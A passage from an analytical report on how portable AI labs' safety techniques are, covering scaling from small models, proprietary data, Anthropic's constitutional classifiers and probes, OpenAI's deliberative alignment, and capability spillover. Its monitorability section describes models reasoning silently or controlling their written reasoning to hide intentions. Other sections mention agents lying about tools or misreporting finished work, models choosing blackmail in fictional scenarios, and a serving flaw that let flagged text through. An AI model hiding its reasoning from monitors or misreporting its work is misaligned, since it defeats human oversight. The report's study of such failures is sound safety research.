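| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 76% |

The shares, which are calculated from their scores, show no clear trend with size, but one would be hard to detect with only three models from different families, all under 10 billion parameters. There is better evidence that the method works similarly on different models. The average correlation between the models' preferences among about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving persona.

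A team mostly of outsiders (one of the four authors works at Anthropic) built a working version from a public outline, which suggests that the basic idea is portable. These results don't show how close the open version comes to the labs' own. Staying in character is also a different goal from being safe, since one of the personas is malicious.

### From small models to production models

One objection is that success on a small model may not carry over to a frontier model. A technique could then pass every test that outsiders can afford to run and still fail on frontier models, where the danger is greatest.

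Chen and colleagues offer some reassurance. They used AI agents to search for training methods to counter ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents worked on open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt had roughly 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced scores on three tests of general ability.

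The best method for each failure closed from 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

The largest model in that transfer test was still small, at 14 billion parameters. The test also compared only two model sizes for each method, and for four of the ten failures the larger model came from a different family. The results therefore support portability among small models but can't establish a trend with size.

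Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 start a new search on a production model, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using an early checkpoint that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. They did not test whether the small-model methods would carry over to this model. The agent could create training data but could not invent new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

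This is a striking result for the search procedure, although the agent was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score. A developer may therefore not need methods that carry over from small models, because it can run a new search on its own model. The researchers have published their code and say an agent costs roughly $4 an hour. They have not tested whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier models usually go through.

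Wen and colleagues tried a direct transfer, and it failed. On the small models, the method that corrects labels using output probabilities had recovered 78% of the performance lost by relying on the weak model's labels, compared with 23% for the best of four existing methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. When the team applied the new method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

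The objection is therefore right in at least one case, but size may not have been the cause. The production data also differed, and the method relies on the strong model having clear preferences between pairs of answers. On that data, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's preferences because they asked it only for a one-letter choice, without letting it reason first.

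Their explanation suggests that before moving a method to a larger model, a developer can check whether the pattern the method exploits is still present. In this case, the check would have required only output probabilities and a sample of the new data. When the reason for a method's success is unknown, developers can't run this check, and the results from small models deserve less trust.

A portability verdict should therefore state the largest model size on which anyone has tested the technique. A finding that a technique works on open-weight models up to 14 billion parameters is useful to the many developers who release models of that size, but it is weak evidence about a frontier model. Failure on a small model is also ambiguous, since the model may lack an ability that the technique requires.

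### Findings that depend on a lab's checkpoints

Some safety work is easy to publish but hard for outsiders to reproduce at any scale. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how the stages of training at OpenAI affect this monitoring.

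The researchers measured two abilities that make monitoring less reliable. The first is solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor with nothing to read. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which could let a model hide its intentions. Base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, were better at reasoning silently, and some changes in model design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

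This finding is useful at the lowest disclosure level because a developer can plan for weaker monitoring without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. However, reproducing the full study on frontier models requires grade 5 access, which outsiders don't have. They would need base models of different quality and design, along with copies from before and after reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can check parts of the labs' work on monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test datasets for monitorability and the code for its main measure, so outsiders can run the same tests on open-weight models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, found further evidence that better text prediction goes with better silent reasoning, and called on all frontier labs to publish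 the relationship for their own models. The British AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, has independent evidence that monitorability is declining in general. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

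The effect of individual training stages is harder for outsiders to check. In earlier research on OpenAI's reasoning models and two open-weight families, larger models were somewhat better at controlling their written reasoning, but this control fell quickly with more post-training. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, one part of post-training, can increase this control. The two results may be compatible, since they cover different models and post-training includes other steps. Outsiders would need checkpoints from before and after each step to find out.

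A remedy may depend less on frontier weights than the finding that prompted it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. The method needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Developers could test this on any model they can fine-tune, without access to OpenAI's checkpoints. It is less clear that the method would help with a frontier model that can solve the problem without written reasoning, because such a model could write an informative explanation without needing it to reach the answer.

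## Dependence on proprietary data and infrastructure

A developer with a strong model and plenty of computing power may still be unable to use another lab's safety technique, because the technique needs conversations that only the lab has or software that only the lab runs. On the evidence so far, outsiders can usually find a substitute for the data, but the infrastructure is harder to replace.

### Consumed, generated and revealing data

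An outsider's chance of replacing the private data used in a lab's safety technique depends on the kind of data. Some techniques use data that the lab has collected, such as user conversations, human ratings of answers or logs of past incidents. Others train on examples that the lab's own model wrote. Still others use data that the lab guards mainly because it would show competitors how the lab trains its models, such as the proportions of different sources in a training set.

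Dependence on user conversations is the best-measured case. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that uses them to forecast a model's behaviour after release. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, deletes the final reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. An automated judge then counts how often the model misbehaves in the new replies. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models.

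OpenAI also ran the test on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, while those based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44. If the true rate of some failure is 10 in 100,000, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 24 or about 4 in 100,000. This loss of accuracy is tolerable because an auditor mainly needs to distinguish common failures from rare ones, and some failures are thousands of times more common than others.

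The loss is much larger than average for AI agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked separately at the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

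Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full written reasoning either, but this mattered less. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 (these figures cover more models than OpenAI's 2.44). For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, and they could measure WildChat's accuracy only because they had the production data to compare it with. Outsiders can now use the public conversations knowing roughly how far to trust them, but can't find out whether those conversations will still be a good substitute for next year's product. A lab can therefore make such a technique more portable by publishing a similar comparison, without releasing private conversations.

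Human ratings are easier to replace than incident logs, because a developer can hire its own raters or have a model do the rating. Incident logs record rare events, including deliberate attacks, and a public sample will miss most of these. Even with production data, OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Developers can invent incidents, but these will only cover failures that someone has anticipated.

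When a lab generates data with its own model, an outsider without access to that model can give the same instructions to another one. How much benefit is lost depends on how well the other model carries them out. For example, Anthropic's ethical-advice training lost nearly all its benefit without a final rewrite by Claude.

A lab loses no performance by replacing revealing data, because it needs the substitute only for publication. For example, a lab that filters dangerous text out of its training data can report how the filter performs on a public collection of web pages and keep using the filter on its own data.

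### Replacing private data before publication

Hemmadi (2024) reports in *Publish or profit* that ServiceNow, a business-software company with an AI research group, is less likely to publish work on technology it is currently building into products. When it does publish such work, it replaces its proprietary datasets with public ones. Nicolas Chapados, its vice-president of research, explained, "We want to maintain our ability to operate as an AI vendor." The company sometimes also files for intellectual property protection before releasing a paper.

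Reproducing a result from private data on public data is a practice from commercial AI research in general, but it would also make a safety technique more separable. It would reduce exposure, because readers never see the private data, and increase portability, because they can obtain the public data and repeat the result themselves.

However, the published result is then about a slightly different technique. If the method works because of something unusual in the private data, the public version will be weaker, and readers can't tell whether the lab has a better one. The lab can solve this by reporting both results, as OpenAI did with its 1.75 and 2.44. This discloses only the finding for the private data (disclosure level 1) but the full recipe for the public data (level 3).

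Replacing proprietary data does not help when the dataset is the contribution. A company may then have to decide project by project whether to release its data. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released both the model and the training data for Aya, a research model that works in 101 languages. According to Hemmadi, Cohere holds back proprietary data used for its commercial models, along with some performance improvements, for business and safety reasons.

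### Constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. For instance, the rules on chemical weapons forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

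The table lists what each step needs and whether outsiders have it. The substitutes in the last column are suggestions.

| Step | What Anthropic used | Private? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rules | Staff knowledge of the threat | No, the paper includes them | None needed |
| 2. Generate harmful and harmless questions and answers | A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse | Yes | An open-weight model that will write such examples |
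| 3. Vary the examples by translating, rewording and disguising them | Language models and a list of known disguises | Partly | Published research on attacks |
| 4. Add ordinary harmless conversations | Data from outside contractors | Yes | WildChat |
| 5. Train the filters | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model | Yes | A small open-weight model |
| 6. Choose the thresholds for blocking | Two public datasets and a set of test attacks | Partly | The same public datasets, with the developer's own attacks |
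| 7. Measure needless refusals | 5,000 conversations from Claude's users | Yes | WildChat |

The method uses user conversations only at the last step, to measure the filters rather than train them. The helpful-only model is the hardest input to replace. Anthropic would have reason to withhold it even if every rival lab had one, because it answers dangerous questions by design. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of the method, citing the security of the system.

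The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which was far too strict for a commercial product. The team then wrote many more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds, varied the examples further and moved to a smaller model. The improved filters for chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The guarded model refused over 95% of a set of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model with only its own safety training. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when the team applied it to the wider set of weapons. An outsider with only the outline could easily start with a refusal rate near 44% and would have to find most of these adjustments alone.

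Refusals and costs have since come down. The system in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, starts with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations while it writes. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The team tried this for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared it with three other designs:

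| Design | Compute, relative to the earlier generation | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation: separate filters for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the earlier generation had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of their other designs refused less than the final one. The main advance is the reduction in compute. If the 23.7% overhead from 2025 also held for the newer baseline, the final system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

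The probe takes very little compute. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a score z = W·a + b, where a is the list of activations from all layers, and W and b are numbers learned in training. It then averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. During training, each position t counts in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ is a constant. High-scoring positions therefore count most, and the probe is not penalised for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

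Cunningham and colleagues tested the averaging and the weighting separately. Each made the probe more robust, and the two together worked best. Choices like these are easy to leave out of an outline, but publishing them saves other developers much trial and error. They also found that a quarter of the training data was enough for the probe.

The probe takes less compute than the 2025 filters but is less separable in one respect. It needs the model's activations (grade 3 access), so only an organisation that runs the model itself can use one. The filters need only text, so a company that rents somebody else's model through an interface could put them around it. An organisation that runs the model itself could train its own probe from the published method. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the compute required using an open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B. A probe on all its layers would take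 about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a reasoning model to consult safety rules in its chain of thought. The procedure has six steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. The model is private.
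2. Staff write a specification, with rules for each category of sensitive request. OpenAI publishes general usage policies, but this text is internal.
3. The company puts the relevant rules into the prompt along with a request. The model reasons about the rules and answers, and the company then deletes the rules from the example. The resulting examples are private.
4. A second model, which can see the rules, scores the examples, and the company discards the poor ones. The scoring model is private.
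5. OpenAI trains the first model on the remaining examples. Since the rules are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall them.
6. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers that the scoring model rates highly. The training system is private.

Almost everything here is private, yet outsiders rebuilt much of it within four months. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote that earlier work had not provided concrete policies or datasets, so they made their own. They wrote rules for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 public sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, generated the reasoning and answers. GPT-4o, which anyone could use for a fee, graded them, and the researchers kept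 1,000 of the examples with perfect scores.

They trained five open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on these examples. Safety improved by 40% on average across four tests, and reasoning ability fell by 1.1%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of safe responses rose from 55.7% to 94.6%. Training a model of that size took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. They did not use reinforcement learning, so step 6 is not essential for a large gain. It is unclear how close their results came to OpenAI's, because the models and most of the tests were different.

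The quality of the model that writes the training examples matters more than whether the original examples are secret. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers for six student models of various sizes. Larger teachers wrote safer examples but did not reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers clearly damaged their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost 48–57% of its performance on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The students also kept some unsafe habits from before the training, even when the researchers added reinforcement learning.

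OpenAI's version avoids the mismatch between teacher and student because the model learns from examples it wrote itself. Outsiders can do the same, as in *ThinkSafe* (2026), where the model under training generates its own safety data from public prompts. The researchers released their code, data and trained add-ons. A developer with a good reasoning model therefore needs little from OpenAI beyond the outline. If the model is weak, the developer can use examples from a stronger open-weight model, as *RealSafe-R1* (2025) did with DeepSeek-R1, but should check how this affects general ability.

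OpenAI's reasoning examples also count as revealing data. Researchers trained smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and competitors could do the same with OpenAI's. OpenAI would take much less risk by describing how it made the examples than by releasing them.

### Serving, monitoring and training systems

Even a technique published with a full recipe and public data depends on the serving system, the software that runs a model for its users. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, must score a reply as the model produces it, and the serving system must stop the text before the user sees the harmful part. While outsiders were testing the first classifiers, one report seemed to show a complete failure. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the serving system, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Another company could copy the classifier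 perfectly and still make the same mistake in its own serving system.

Fourteen of the 29 authors on the 2026 system worked on infrastructure for its probes and classifiers, which gives some idea of the effort involved. The two-classifier design cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier, partly because of newer models and a more efficient serving pipeline.

Monitoring at production scale depends partly on having enough conversations to measure rare refusals. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations, the size that Sharma and colleagues used, would contain only two or three refusals. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes around 100 refusals, or 200,000 conversations. WildChat, which is public, is large enough for that and gives a usable estimate. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and on production traffic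 these refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The public data therefore overstated refusals by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. But developers can't use a fixed collection of old conversations to detect when users start to behave differently, and detecting such changes is a large part of the purpose of monitoring.

For OpenAI's deployment simulation, infrastructure may matter more than the conversations. OpenAI found that the largest source of error, especially in the worst forecasts, was the difference between the simulated system and the real one. Changes in what users asked for mattered less. An outsider who obtained the conversations would still have to imitate ChatGPT's search, file handling and other tools.

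The imitation is hardest for agents, since a single task may involve hundreds of calls to other software. OpenAI used a language model to simulate that software. At first, a judge comparing simulated and real sessions mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then drew on its own internal resources to give the simulator the original code repository, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only connections to other systems. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

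Training systems are a smaller obstacle, at least for small models. Pathmanathan and Huang ran the reinforcement-learning stage with a published algorithm and used Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, to score the answers.

### Tacit knowledge and permissive action links

Making these systems work takes some knowledge that isn't in the code or documentation, such as which settings are fragile and which odd results can be ignored. Engineers learn this from experience, so a recipient may need to talk to them, which gives the lab less control over what it reveals.

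A nuclear state benefits if its rivals' weapons are safe from accidents and unauthorised use, so it has a reason to share safety technology even with an enemy. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) found that the risk of exposing weapons secrets this way depends on how complex the technology is. If a device is simple, the rival's engineers can build their own version from a description, and neither side learns much else about the other's weapons. A complex device requires too much tacit knowledge for a description to be enough, so experts from the two countries have to work closely together, and their discussions may expose secrets about the weapons.

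Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, partly because it feared that someone there might use one without the president's approval. The first models were fairly simple combination locks. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to adopt the idea, and a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described it in a public speech in December 1962. Soviet engineers could design their own locks without seeing an American one.

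Later versions were more sophisticated and more deeply embedded in the warhead, so explaining them could mean discussing the weapon's design. The United States considered sharing the technology with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001, but withheld it both times. This history fits Ding's argument, but other things had changed besides complexity. American officials also worried about legal limits on nuclear assistance, and Pakistan feared that an American device might contain a hidden off switch.

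RAND concludes from the same history that a record of engagement between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. This complicates the advice to avoid technical subjects, because specialists who have never discussed anything technical will have little record of engagement.

### Complexity as a warning sign

Ding's argument might seem to support adding a technique's complexity as a criterion. Complexity would be a distinct criterion only if it made a technique harder to separate even when the technique did not depend on private weights, scale, data or infrastructure.

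A technique's complexity does not determine how easily it separates. The British testing platform Inspect is a large piece of software, but anyone can download and run it. The constitutional classifiers take seven steps to build, but outsiders can find substitutes for most of the private inputs. A trained probe is simple, just a single weighted sum, but it fits only one model. Even a short list of topics to block could reveal a lot if a lab had compiled it from its incident logs.

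Complexity is better treated as a warning sign than as a separate criterion. A technique with many interacting parts is more likely to include one that depends on private data or unwritten know-how. Outsiders also tend to need a full recipe or code, rather than an outline, to make such a technique work. Once an assessor has identified these dependencies, counting complexity as well would penalise the technique twice. Unwritten know-how should still be assessed, and it fits best under infrastructure because it mostly concerns how to build and run the systems around the model.

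The nuclear analogy also fails because software can be copied. Working code contains many of the small decisions that a written description omits, so a lab can pass them on without meeting the recipient. The recipient can run the code on an open-weight model, change one setting at a time and learn from the results. AI agents can also do some of this experimenting, as Chen and colleagues showed with their search on a production Claude model.

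Copying removes much of the need for contact, but it can increase exposure. Two governments that meet can choose who attends and stop if the questions go too far, while a lab that publishes code reveals all of it to every competitor at once and can't take it back. However, the lab can review the code line by line before release and remove anything it wants to keep secret, which is harder to do in a conversation.

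The analogy holds better for serving and monitoring systems. Code written for one company's servers may not run on another's, and much of it shows how that company delivers its products. If a second lab wanted to run a probe on millions of conversations a day, its engineers would probably learn fastest from people who had already done it, but those people would find it hard to explain the probe without also explaining the serving system.

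## Spillover into general capability and product quality

When a developer successfully uses another lab's safety technique, the technique may also make the developer's model more capable in general (capability spillover) or change how well its product serves customers (product-quality spillover). Both kinds of spillover affect how much proprietary capability a lab exposes by sharing a technique. If a safety method is part of what makes a lab's assistant good, sharing the full method also reveals part of how to build the assistant.

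A safety technique can improve product quality without improving general capability, or the reverse. Training a model to stop lecturing its users makes it more pleasant to use but no better at mathematics. Having a model check every answer three times for errors and harm may help it get more answers right, but customers wait longer and pay more.

Comparisons of whole models also suggest that capability and appeal to users are related but distinct. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compares a general measure of capability with the rankings on LMArena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Across 69 models, the capability and preference rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so capability accounts for about half of the variation in the preference ranking.

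### A capability score from a table of benchmarks

To measure capability spillover, researchers first need a single number for general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, derived one from ordinary test results. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks a developer could improve on just by building a more capable model. Their title is their name for presenting capability gains as safety progress. The method has five steps:

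1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same spread.
3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, with squares that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of the columns varies most from model to model.
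4. Calculate that weighted sum for each model. The result is its capability score.
5. Orient each safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, and calculate its Spearman correlation with the capability scores.

Ren and colleagues analysed scores on 12 capability benchmarks, treating 26 chat models and 27 base models separately. A single number for each model, its score on the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models.

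The table shows the method on five imaginary models, with invented percentages.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 25 | −2.05 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 15 | −1.22 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 35 | −0.40 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 45 | 1.22 | 50 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 55 | 2.45 | 70 | 55 |

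The knowledge scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model A's score of 50 becomes −1.41. Its maths and coding scores become −1.41 and −0.71. The first principal component has weights of 0.61 for knowledge and 0.56 each for maths and coding. Knowledge gets slightly more weight because it has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of only 0.7 with each other. Model A's capability score is therefore 0.61 × (−1.41) + 0.56 × (−1.41) + 0.56 × (−0.71) = −2.05. In this example the component captures 89% of the variance.

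The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The models rank in the same order on truthfulness as on capability, except that C and D are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A developer could probably raise the truthfulness score by training a more capable model, but would need another method to raise jailbreak resistance.

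### Safety benchmarks that tracked capability

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
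|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that an AI judge prefers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Answering hard science questions, for research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | 0.62 |
| Expressing confidence that matches accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
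| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Small differences in measurement could change the verdict on whether a safety technique is separable from capability. Calibration had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy when measured by RMS calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was 0.96 with the Brier score, another common measure, because it also rewards a model for being right.

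These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, of which Llama 3 70B was among the most capable. Later studies extend the analysis using different models, tests and measures of capability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, still found a single dominant component across 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard. It captured 79.4% of the variance across twelve benchmarks, none of them about safety.

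*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun with safety benchmarks, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another. The correlation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, meaning that more capable models did worse on those tests. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

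Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did, in the part of their data where they could compare the two. Several of the benchmarks at the top of the 2024 table use multiple-choice questions, like many capability tests, while the jailbreak tests judge free-form replies, so some of the difference between them may come from the format.

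Honesty can be mistaken for capability unless the two are measured separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Other recent results also show that greater capability brings little automatic gain in safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena scores. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests models on human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same developer, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

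Such correlations are unreliable when there are few models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) at first found a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The five-model example above would therefore be worthless as evidence even if its numbers were real.

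### Why correlations cannot judge a single technique

A correlation across models reflects how developers have built models so far, so it cannot show what one technique does to one model. More capable models are usually newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training. Scores on a safety benchmark can therefore rise with capability even if capability did not contribute to the improvement.

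A reader raised this objection below *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024). The reader added that the WMDP correlation could turn positive if developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models. adamk, one of the researchers, agreed that the correlations do not establish causation and may not persist in models that use new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models improve.

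That is a reasonable use, but a lab deciding whether to publish a method needs to know whether the method itself raises capability. A correlation of 0.8 between capability and a safety benchmark does not show this. For instance, training on honest answers might raise the benchmark score without changing the model's mathematical ability.

The audit by Wang and colleagues also suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. They compared models from seven developers after adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and more than half of the remaining variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The study could not isolate the cause, but something other than general knowledge made some companies' models safer than others.

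### The with-and-without test

A better test compares two versions of the same model, one with the technique and one without it. Holding the model constant is an established practice that Ren and colleagues discuss. The three-part version here is a working proposal:

- ΔS is the change in safety, for instance in how often the model deceives users.
- ΔC is the change in general ability on a fixed set of capability benchmarks. It measures capability spillover.
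- ΔP is the change in customer preference, speed and price. It measures product-quality spillover.

The versions with and without the safety technique should start from the same checkpoint and get the same amount of further training. Otherwise the technique gets credit for the effects of extra training. The version without the technique should use the best ordinary alternative, because a weak baseline makes any method look valuable. Testers should try several prompts on both versions so that they do not mistake a model that is easier to instruct for a more capable one.

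Researchers already commonly measure the safety gain, ΔS, which is one part of the test. For example, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on steering methods, which adjust a model's internal activations while it writes. On the MASK honesty test, an open-weight Llama model gave honest answers 53.6% of the time without steering and 75.5% to 81.2% of the time with it, so ΔS was 22 to 28 percentage points, depending on the method. These figures don't measure spillover, which would require the same comparison on capability benchmarks and with customers.

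Running the benchmarks is cheap. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips to test their 53 models, or about 20 hours each. Testing two versions of one model would take about 40 hours and cost $120 at an assumed $3 an hour. A very large model would cost more.

Safety benchmarks can be made even cheaper to run. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of up to 192 models, then chose each model's next question based on its earlier answers. About ten questions were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97–99%. However, short tests detect large effects better than small ones, and spillover may be small.

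Customer preference takes more work to measure because people have to read the answers. Measuring a win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons, or 120 hours of work at three minutes each.

Training a second model for comparison can be the largest cost of the test. If the technique is a short stage of post-training, the lab only has to repeat or skip that stage. If it is a filter on the pretraining data, a full test requires a second pretraining run, which no lab would pay for at frontier scale. The lab would have to test the filter on smaller models, without being sure that the result carries over to larger ones.

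Ren and colleagues are sceptical of relying on this kind of comparison. They say that norms such as holding the model constant have been weak, because later researchers ignored them and improved their scores by using better models. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design. Their argument is strong for measuring progress across a whole field, but weaker for a lab judging its own technique, since the lab controls both versions and has no reason to fool itself. Outsiders who depend on the lab's published figures should still check that the two versions differed only in the technique.

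### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case of spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and became a standard way to build chatbots. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but find hard to write down. People compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the system learned to produce the behaviour they preferred. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

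Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. They called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements, and the training had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. This step is supervised training, with no reinforcement learning.
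2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂, training reduces −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.
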